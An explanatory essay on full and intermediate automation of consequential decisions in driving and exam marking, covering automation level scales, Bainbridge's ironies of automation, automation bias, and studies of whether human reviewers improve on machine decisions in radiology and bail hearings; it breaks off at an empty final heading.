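# Full and intermediate automation of high-stakes decisions in driving and education

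## What counts as full or intermediate automation of a consequential decision?

Automating a decision means giving a machine some or all of the work of making it and carrying it out. People readily accept this when a thermostat controls the heating, but it is harder to accept when a mistake can injure someone or deprive a student of a university place. In those cases, institutions often seek a compromise in which the machine does most of the work and a person remains on hand.

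A person "nearby" an automated system may oversee everything it does or only a small part. A driver on the motorway can use a feature that steers and keeps her distance from the car in front, but she has to watch the road the whole time and take the wheel if the car starts to drift. In an exam office, software might mark 1,000 essays and an examiner might check 100 of those marks before the results go out, without ever seeing the other 900 essays.

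Automated driving and essay-marking systems both make consequential decisions, meaning decisions that can seriously affect a person's safety, rights, education or livelihood. An essay mark is a single decision about one named student, and someone can review it later. Driving involves many small choices about speed and position, nearly all of them harmless, and no one can tell beforehand which ones will cause harm.

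Automation is full when the machine makes and carries out the individual decision with no person approving or supervising it at the time. It is intermediate when the machine does much of the deciding but a person must approve, supervise or take over. "At the time" matters here: an examiner who re-marks an essay after a complaint does not make the original marking any less automated. (The law draws its own lines, and European data protection law, for one, turns on whether a decision rests solely on automated processing.)

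### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from the seabed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles that a person steers from a distance. No computer of the time could run such a vehicle alone, so the useful question was how much of the job an operator could hand over. Their scale has ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it in roughly these steps:

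1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only on request.
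9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

In an exam office, level 4 on this scale means that the software suggests a mark and the examiner can give a different one. At level 5, the software's mark takes effect only if she signs it off. At level 6, it takes effect unless she objects by a set deadline. Levels 5 and 6 are clearly intermediate automation. Level 4 is a borderline case because the examiner formally decides, but if she accepts every suggestion, the software largely determines the marks.

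From level 7 upward, the system issues the mark without giving the examiner a chance to stop it. This is already full automation, although the scale runs to level 10. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the examiner finds out afterwards, which matters because nobody can correct a decision they never hear about.

A single number doesn't show which parts of a task are automated, so Parasuraman and his co-authors split a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In essay marking, gathering means getting the handwriting into readable form, analysing means estimating how good the essay is, choosing means settling on a mark, and acting means entering the mark in the student's record. One exam board might automate everything except the choice, while another might let the software choose the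 mark and have a clerk type it in. Both boards could describe themselves as "partly automated", although a person decides the mark only at the first.

Automating the choice itself also seems to cause the most trouble. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research for a project at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They read it as showing that automating the other three stages tends to bring more benefit, fewer problems and readier acceptance. They also report that Parasuraman and his co-authors advised only low to moderate automation of choosing and acting when the stakes are high, because they worried about what happens when a person must suddenly take over from a failed machine.

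One can accept the four stages without accepting this recommendation about design. Irons and colleagues note that some researchers also object to the scale itself, because levels leave out how the person and the machine work together. For example, the ten steps have no obvious place for a teacher who debates a mark with a chatbot, each revising in response to the other.

### The six levels for cars

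Driving has its own scale, which most regulators and carmakers use. SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, first issued it in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. The table combines SAE's level names with the plain-language descriptions of each role in *Levels of Automation*, a chart from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The "fallback" is whoever must keep the car safe when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operating domain, which is the roads, weather and speeds it is approved for.

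| SAE level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1: Driver assistance | Person, with continuous help on steering or speed | Person | Person |
| 2: Partial driving automation | Person, with continuous help on steering and speed together | Person | Person |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System, within its operating domain | System | Person, on request |
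| 4: High driving automation | System, within its operating domain | System | System |
| 5: Full driving automation | System, in all conditions | System | System |

The woman on the motorway is at Level 2, so she is still driving, though it may feel to her as if the car is. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that reproduces SAE's chart, gives a "traffic jam chauffeur" as an example of Level 3 and a local driverless taxi as one of Level 4.

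The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is larger in practice than it looks in the table. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, so a system may have one without the other. If a sensor fails at Level 3, the car signals to the person in the driver's seat, who has to take over. If that person does nothing, the car may do something crude such as stop in its lane, an example from ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the later joint version of the standard. At Level 4, the system has to bring the car to a stable, low-risk state by itself, even after a complete loss of power.

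A level on the scale applies to the feature in use at that moment, so one car can be at Level 1 on a country road and Level 3 in a motorway jam. The levels don't measure safety, so a bad system can still be Level 4. The 2018 edition is meant to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative".

SAE International defines each role by the system's design, regardless of what people then do. A driver who has stopped watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still counts as the driver. This is reasonable for a standard, which has to give every feature a stable label, but it means a car can count as supervised while nobody is supervising it. Marking can likewise count as supervised when an examiner signs off 400 marks an hour. The label records only the job a person was assigned, so whether they can do it has to be established empirically.

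SAE reserves the word "full" for Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere. For the question of who decides, a Level 4 taxi inside its operating domain also counts as full automation, because no one in the car is supervising it or standing by to drive. Level 2 is intermediate, and so is Level 3, since a person must still take over on request.

### The same levels in a classroom

*Personalisation of learning* (2021), a chapter that education researcher Inge Molenaar wrote for the OECD, applies the levels of car automation to schools. It keeps the numbering from 0 to 5, with the teacher in the role of the driver.

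At Level 0 the teacher runs everything. At Level 1 software hands out materials or shows the teacher a dashboard of who got what wrong, and the teacher makes all the decisions. At Level 2 the software takes over particular tasks while the teacher monitors it throughout. Molenaar's example is Snappet, which picks each child's next maths problem. When she wrote, 2,800 Dutch schools were using it, about 45% of the country's primary schools. At Level 3 the software takes over a wider set of tasks and alerts the teacher when a student falls behind the expected pace. Cognitive Tutor, an American maths program at this level, chooses problems and comments on each step of a solution. At Level 4 the software runs the learning within one subject and the teacher need not monitor it. At Level 5 it would do so across all subjects, with no teacher.

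The analogy between driving and education holds best for the handover of control. In both, the human has less duty to watch as the machine takes on more of the task, and intermediate automation needs a signal for the human to take over again. For any school software, it is useful to ask who is meant to be watching and what would make them step in.

The comparison with driving fits less well at Level 3. A driver at SAE Level 3 may stop watching the road and only has to remain available. Molenaar's Level 3 teacher still monitors the software, though less closely than at Level 2. Anyone who assumes "Level 3" means the same thing as it does for cars will underestimate how much monitoring the teacher still does.

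The top of the scale is also a problem for education. Level 5 is at least a coherent goal for a car, because the task is to reach a destination safely. The OECD chapter warns that full automation "may never be appropriate" in education or medicine, and Molenaar points out that schools aim at much more than knowledge of a subject. Children also learn together in groups led by one teacher, and software built for one child at a screen is poorly suited to such groups. She reports that teachers often feel these programs push them out of the loop, and thinks this may explain why few schools have adopted the more advanced ones.

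Another limitation is that her levels describe how lessons are run and barely cover high-stakes decisions, such as grading a final exam or rejecting an applicant. Picking the next maths problem for a nine-year-old, by contrast, is a low-stakes choice that the software can revise a minute later. The ten-step scale and the four stages are better suited to marking and selection.

### Watching every case, or dividing the cases

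People often describe intermediate automation as keeping "a human in the loop". The phrase covers two arrangements that have little in common.

In supervised automation, the machine acts and a person watches every case, ready to intervene. The Level 2 driver is the standard example. For a long time, engineers assigned each task entirely to either the person or the machine. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), interest in intermediate levels arose from the hope that they would keep operators involved and aware of the situation. There was already reason for doubt about the supervisor's job, which the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

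In case routing, the machine decides some cases alone and sends the others to a person. Irons and colleagues list such arrangements among the ways to do a task at large scale. The person and the AI can divide the work, or the person can set rules for different types of case. They add that all such schemes leave some cases to run without human intervention; those cases are fully automated.

In the example of the 1,000 essays, the software could also estimate its confidence in each mark and send the examiner only the 100 essays with the lowest confidence. This works only if the essays it sends are the ones that need her attention. If it gives a brilliant essay in an unusual style a low mark with high confidence, she never sees that essay. Under supervision she would see all 1,000 essays, but she might not notice the mistake. Because the first scheme fails through bad sorting and supervision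 fails through inattention or deference, an experiment on one tells us little about the other.

If the 100 essays are instead a random sample, the check is an audit. It can show, for example, that the software is too harsh on average or unreliable on long answers, but it does little for individual students. If 50 of the 1,000 marks are wrong, a random check of 100 will find about five of them, even if the examiner never misses an error. An exam board that says "human examiners check our automated marks" could mean any of these schemes.

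A Level 3 car works partly like case routing, since the system handles ordinary stretches alone and passes difficult moments to a person. But an essay can wait for an examiner, whereas the driver has to respond at once after being allowed to look away. Level 4 services route trips in advance, because the operator fixes the operating domain and human drivers take the trips outside it.

### The people who remain

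Many people are still involved when individual decisions are fully automated. Some set the rules, as when an exam board writes the marking scheme, sets the pass mark and decides which papers the software may mark. In driving, SAE's definition of the task excludes the choice of whether, when and where to travel, so a person still makes that choice even with a Level 5 car.

People also look after driverless cars while they operate. The organisation that puts the cars on the road, which SAE International calls the "dispatching entity", checks that each vehicle is ready and switches the driving system on and off. A human driver, on board or remote, may also take over temporarily, for instance after a system failure or when conditions briefly fall outside the operating domain.

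The 2021 revision added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving". In remote assistance, a person remotely gives the car information or advice when it meets something it cannot handle, such as a blocked lane, while the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person drives the car. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a committee member called the addition of these terms one of the more important changes in the revision.

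Remote help makes it harder to distinguish full from intermediate automation. If an employee in a control room watches one car continuously, ready to brake, the car is supervised even though the employee is remote. If the employee instead answers occasional questions from many cars, the driving is fully automated except for the occasional hard case, which goes to a person. A company can call both arrangements "driverless", so passengers can't tell from the name alone which one they are getting.

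Auditors and appeal examiners review decisions after they have been made. Auditors look for patterns across thousands of decisions and can get the system changed for everyone who comes later. Appeal examiners can correct individual cases, but only for students who appeal, and students have little reason to appeal a mark that is wrong but plausible.

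## Why might intermediate automation be worse than either extreme?

Intermediate automation keeps a person there to catch the machine's mistakes. Since the early 1980s, researchers who study factories and cockpits have warned that this arrangement can be more dangerous than it looks, because working beside the machine makes people worse at backing it up.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It discusses chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. Its argument starts with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to remove him by automating as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought about how to support.

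The work left to the human is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. These skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. She also has to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual.

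Taking over also requires knowledge. Operators remember how a plant behaves by using that knowledge regularly, and they need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

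Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor something that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Even an alert operator may be unable to check the machine. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A computer can decide faster than the operator and take more into account, so she can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant uses the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree.

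Her remedies included regular hands-on practice, simulators and better alarms. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also thought the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

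The argument draws on other people's findings, and it is stronger for some tasks than for others. Bainbridge observed that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they aren't under time pressure. An examiner who reviews a mark has time that a driver doesn't, so sudden takeover is barely a problem for her. She could still lose her feel for the marking standard if she stops marking essays from scratch.

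### Less intelligent, or more so

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, accepted most of this analysis but drew a different conclusion. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argued that the trouble came from automation at "an intermediate level of intelligence", rather than from too much automation, which people at the time often blamed for industrial accidents. Such automation could take over routine work, but it couldn't handle every abnormality or keep the crew informed. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so.

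One of his examples is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in an outer right engine in 1985. The loss would have pulled the plane to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

Norman then imagined a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain is just as removed from the controls, but the first officer would probably mention that he was having to correct more and more. Norman concluded that the main fault is a lack of feedback. An autopilot that compensates silently can hide a problem until it is too large to fix.

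He admitted that his "more intelligent" option wasn't yet available. A programmer could easily make an autopilot report this symptom, but nobody knew how to make one that would notice the next, different anomaly and mention it as a colleague would. According to a note from 15 years later on his website's copy of *Problem of Automation* (1990), the essay was still relevant, especially as automation moved into cars.

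In a 2014 conference talk, *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman favoured fully automating cars and called it the cure for road deaths, but he thought the transition would be dangerous. A pilot whose autopilot fails may be six miles up, with several minutes to respond and recent simulator training. A driver has one or two seconds, in which a car at 60 mph travels roughly 90 to 180 feet, and has probably had no training since the driving test. Norman therefore rejected the rule, then in force in California and other states, that a trained driver must sit ready to take over an automated car, saying it only sounded sensible.

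Until full automation arrives, he wants drivers to collaborate with the car instead of supervising it. The driver would still choose where to go, when to turn and how fast to travel, while the car handled the precise steering and braking. The car would also warn her as it neared its limits, for example by vibrating the steering wheel.

This would give people work they are good at, but Norman's talk doesn't report a trial of the idea in a car. His main example of success is a team of people and a robot in a disaster-rescue contest. A driver who is choosing a speed may not be looking at a child by the kerb. More involvement can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators did worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

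### What happens to the person

Psychologists have tested separate parts of this argument. The oldest experiments concern vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare signal. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they kept watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a test in which Mackworth had people watch a pointer move one step a second around a blank dial and report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. Their performance dropped sharply after the first half hour, but a 30-minute break restored it fully. Warning them to expect more skips at a certain point made no difference.

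The drop was modest. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind, puts it at about 10% after 30 minutes, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. That is far smaller than Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is "humanly impossible" would suggest. However, Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour, and the chapter reports that people detect rarer signals less accurately and more slowly. If a car's steering feature fails once in several months, the driver's task is much harder than the one Mackworth set.

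Automation bias is a different problem, which concerns what people do when a machine reports what is happening. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simulated aircraft. They tracked a target with a joystick and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. About half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students who had it knew that it was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

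Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the screen showed the correct information.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors. The students who most felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made the most errors.

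Skitka's team then tested remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students who had these two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, down from 3.84), but they missed just as many events the automation didn't flag.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss events that the automation had missed. The same article links the bias to friendly fire in the 2003 Iraq War, when US Patriot missile crews fired on a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen.

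The out-of-the-loop problem appears when a person has to take over. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies specialists' rules), then made the system fail. People who understood the situation poorly were slower to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept more control while the system worked understood the situation better. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of poor understanding was a shift from working things out to passively following along.

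Their result supports the hope behind *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that intermediate automation can keep people involved. If a person will have to take over, it is better that she has already been doing some of the work.

A takeover can be slow even with no machine involved. In a simulator study that Norman cites, United Airlines had captains subtly feign incapacitation during a landing approach. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and 25% of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

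### Better routine work, worse recovery

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and compared this ranking with the results using Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

People generally did better with more automation while it worked (average tau +0.51), but tended to do worse with more automation after it broke down (−0.34). Their awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

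The trade-off was steeper in six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, with averages of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. In an exam office, the equivalent move is from software that highlights weak paragraphs, leaving the examiner to work out the mark, to software that proposes a mark the examiner can simply accept.

This evidence shows that routine performance improves and recovery gets worse as automation increases, but not that intermediate automation is worst overall. Onnasch and colleagues also found no clear optimum, and they doubted simple recipes such as "medium automation is best". A highly automated machine that still needs a person in a crisis has the worst recovery problem. Intermediate automation is the worst option only if the fully automated machine can handle its own failures without human help, as an SAE Level 4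 car is meant to do within its operating domain.

The evidence is also fairly limited. Only nine of the experiments measured how people performed their main task after a breakdown, and most of the participants were students. Results were ranked by whether the differences were statistically significant, which is a poor guide to how large they were. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones.

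Findings from driving are also mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025).

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer reduces accuracy through false overrides, when she changes a correct decision into a wrong one. Missing the machine's mistakes may make her useless, but it doesn't reduce accuracy. A simple model shows when her false overrides outnumber the mistakes she corrects.

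Let the machine make errors at rate *e*. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors and falsely overrides a share *f* of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the machine errors she leaves in place, and the second is the errors she adds. Review helps only if the total is lower than *e*, which means that *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, this gives a threshold for the machine's error rate:

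*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

Suppose an examiner corrects half of the software's wrong marks and spoils 2% of its correct ones. The threshold is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. Here is what she does to 1,000 essays, rounded to whole essays:

| Machine's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
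| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The examiner is equally skilled in every row. When the software is wrong 5% of the time, she reduces the error rate to 4.4%. When it is wrong 1% of the time, she raises the error rate to about 2.5%. With perfect software, she would spoil 2% of the marks. To avoid raising a 1% error rate, she would have to spoil no more than about one correct mark in 200.

This model can be applied to Skitka's experiment. The aid was wrong on 12 of the 100 events, and the students' scores imply that *d* was about 47% and *f* about 5.6%. The threshold is therefore about 10.7%, slightly below the aid's error rate, so the students should have improved slightly on the aid, and they did. With the aid, they got 88.67% of the events right, compared with 88% for the aid alone. If the aid had been wrong 6% of the time and the students had behaved in the same way, they would have raised the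 error rate to about 8.5%. Some of the "false overrides" were probably missed button presses, but the effect on accuracy is the same.

The two kinds of mistake may also differ in how much harm they do. If a false override does *r* times as much harm as an uncorrected machine error, the threshold becomes *rf*/(*d* + *rf*). A driver who brakes for no reason usually does little harm, whereas failing to brake for a pedestrian can kill. If a false override does only a tenth as much harm, the threshold in the example falls from 3.8% to 0.4%, so even a mediocre supervisor can reduce the total harm from a fairly good machine. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 29%. For essay marks, the two kinds of mistake probably do similar harm, since a wrong mark hurts the student whoever gave it.

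So far *d* has stayed fixed, but the vigilance research suggests that it falls as the machine's errors become rarer. Suppose the examiner catches only 20% of the errors once the software's error rate is down to 1%. The threshold then rises to about 9%, and the error rate after review is about 2.8%. Improving the software has made the examiner less useful, because there are fewer errors to catch and she catches a smaller share of them.

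*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that observers often become more reluctant to report anything during a long watch, so they raise fewer false alarms as well as catching fewer signals. If reviewers behave the same way, the examiner's *d* falls, but so does her *f*, which works in her favour. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two, so it stays at 3.8% if both fall by the same proportion. In the extreme case, she accepts everything, and accuracy is exactly what it would be without her, though the exam board still pays for her review.

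The model treats every decision as either right or wrong, which suits a pass/fail result better than a mark out of 100. It also counts all machine errors as equally serious, so if reviewers mainly catch the gross mistakes, the model understates their value. Realistic values of *d* and *f* have to come from field trials of human review.

### Worse than none, or worse than full?

"Partial automation is dangerous" can mean that a person and a machine together do worse than the person would alone, or worse than the machine would alone. Writers often treat these as the same claim, although they need different evidence.

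To show that partial automation is worse than none, a study has to compare people with and without the machine on the same kinds of case, and count routine cases as well as failures. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that participants without the computer outperformed those with it, but this is true of the events that the aid missed, not of all events. Over all 100 events, students with the aid were right 88.67% of the time and students without it 83.68%.

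On these figures, the group without the aid therefore did better overall only if missing a silent event is more than about three times as bad as any other error, which could well be true in a cockpit. A study of only the moments when automation fails will almost always make it look bad, but an overall average can hide a few disasters.

In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman expects automation to reduce the number of car accidents even during the transition to full automation, but he fears that the remaining accidents will be bigger. In his 1989 essay, he notes that aircraft accidents declined as automation spread. He therefore doesn't quite hold the view, often associated with him, that partial automation is worse than none.

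Showing that partial automation is worse than full automation requires comparing it with the machine working alone. In marking, an exam board can easily do this by keeping the software's original marks, having an independent panel decide the correct ones, and checking whether the reviewers' changes brought the marks closer to the panel's. In Skitka's experiment, the corresponding figures were almost equal, at 88% and 88.67%.

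Nobody can run this test on a Level 2 car, because without a driver it would eventually crash. For cars, the comparison has to be between two different machines, a Level 2 car with its driver and a Level 4 car without one, on similar roads. If the Level 4 car proved safer, that would be a reason to build more Level 4 cars, but not to let drivers of Level 2 cars stop watching the road. If crash data showed that drivers do worse with Level 2 features than without them, the obvious response would be to switch the features off until something better is available.

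## Do people improve the machine decisions they review?

Most of the evidence on whether reviewers correct more errors than they add comes from hospitals, courts and welfare offices. The most useful studies compare decisions on the same kind of case made by people alone, by the machine alone, and by people who have seen the machine's advice.

### Teams against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three results. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, so that studies with different scoring systems could be compared. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

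| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People clearly did better with AI advice than without it. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the loss came from tasks where the AI alone outperformed people.

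One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks, and in two of them the AI was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so adding people to the AI raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so adding people cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

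If that is right, it is a problem for human oversight, since institutions often adopt a machine because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it.

The effect also depended on the task. Teamwork lowered performance when the task was to choose among fixed options (−0.27), as most reviewers do, and raised it when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Two popular remedies, showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

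The results behind these averages vary widely, and much of the variation is unexplained. The baseline is also demanding, because it is whichever of the two turned out to perform better, which an institution may not know in advance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the findings apply better to an examiner given a suggested mark than to a driver watching a car steer.

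### Doctors with a machine's second opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what goes wrong. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions they were looking for have no definitive test, so the study treated the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

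The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists' readings contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%. Yet their diagnoses came no closer to the specialists' on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average error by 4%.

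The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they ruled out a disease with high confidence and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but made confident ones perform worse.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a reader updates her beliefs. In slightly simplified notation:

log odds after = *a* × (evidence in the AI's prediction) + *c* × (log odds before)

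For an ideal reader, *a* and *c* both equal 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what she doesn't already know. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its prediction as an independent opinion, although both opinions came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI has detected the same shadow, and its prediction taken alone would multiply the odds by four. If the prediction is based only on the shadow, she should stay at 20%. If she treats it as new evidence, she moves to even odds, or 50%. If she gives it half weight (*a* = 0.5), she still moves to 33%, because she has counted the shadow twice.

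Paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Agarwal and colleagues found that, given how the radiologists behaved, most patients were best diagnosed by either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction. Many more patients would be best diagnosed by AI-assisted radiologists if the radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own information properly.

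*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial that found a similar gap when doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Written cases may overstate a model's ability, since someone has already gathered the facts and put them into words. GPT-4 also dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. Doctors might rely more on a better model, but they would also have fewer errors to correct.

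This was the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review. He searched the literature until August 2026, but he chose studies selectively and excluded preprints, so he may have missed newer studies. His review also includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

AI has a better record when it points to something a doctor can check immediately. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths during the procedure, compared with 40.4% without it. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

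Using AI may weaken people's own skills, as Bainbridge feared. In another study that Sánchez reviews, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Unlike laboratory reviewers, who know they are in an experiment, the 62 bail judges studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) were making real decisions. The data covered 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could ignore its recommendations, and they overrode 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

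A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court, even if her judgement is excellent. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the city had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

This was difficult to answer because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or reoffended if released. But the city assigned judges to cases nearly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the outcomes under lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released the people they detained.

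On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

These better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants who seemed similar. They were no more experienced but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

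The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the objection that they have aims the algorithm ignores. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent crime. A more serious limitation is that the judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that contained the algorithm's recommendation, so they had little chance to learn anything for themselves. A judge who questioned defendants at length might do better, though she might also be swayed by more irrelevant details.

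Letting only the best judges override would be hard, because identifying them takes a long record of past cases. This study had about 610 cases per judge on average, and a new judge has no record.

Reviewers may also follow a machine for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this may be because a mistake has less serious consequences for judges when they can point to a recommendation if the defendant reoffends. An institution therefore can't treat a reviewer's agreement as proof that she checked the machine's recommendation.

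### The option to adjust

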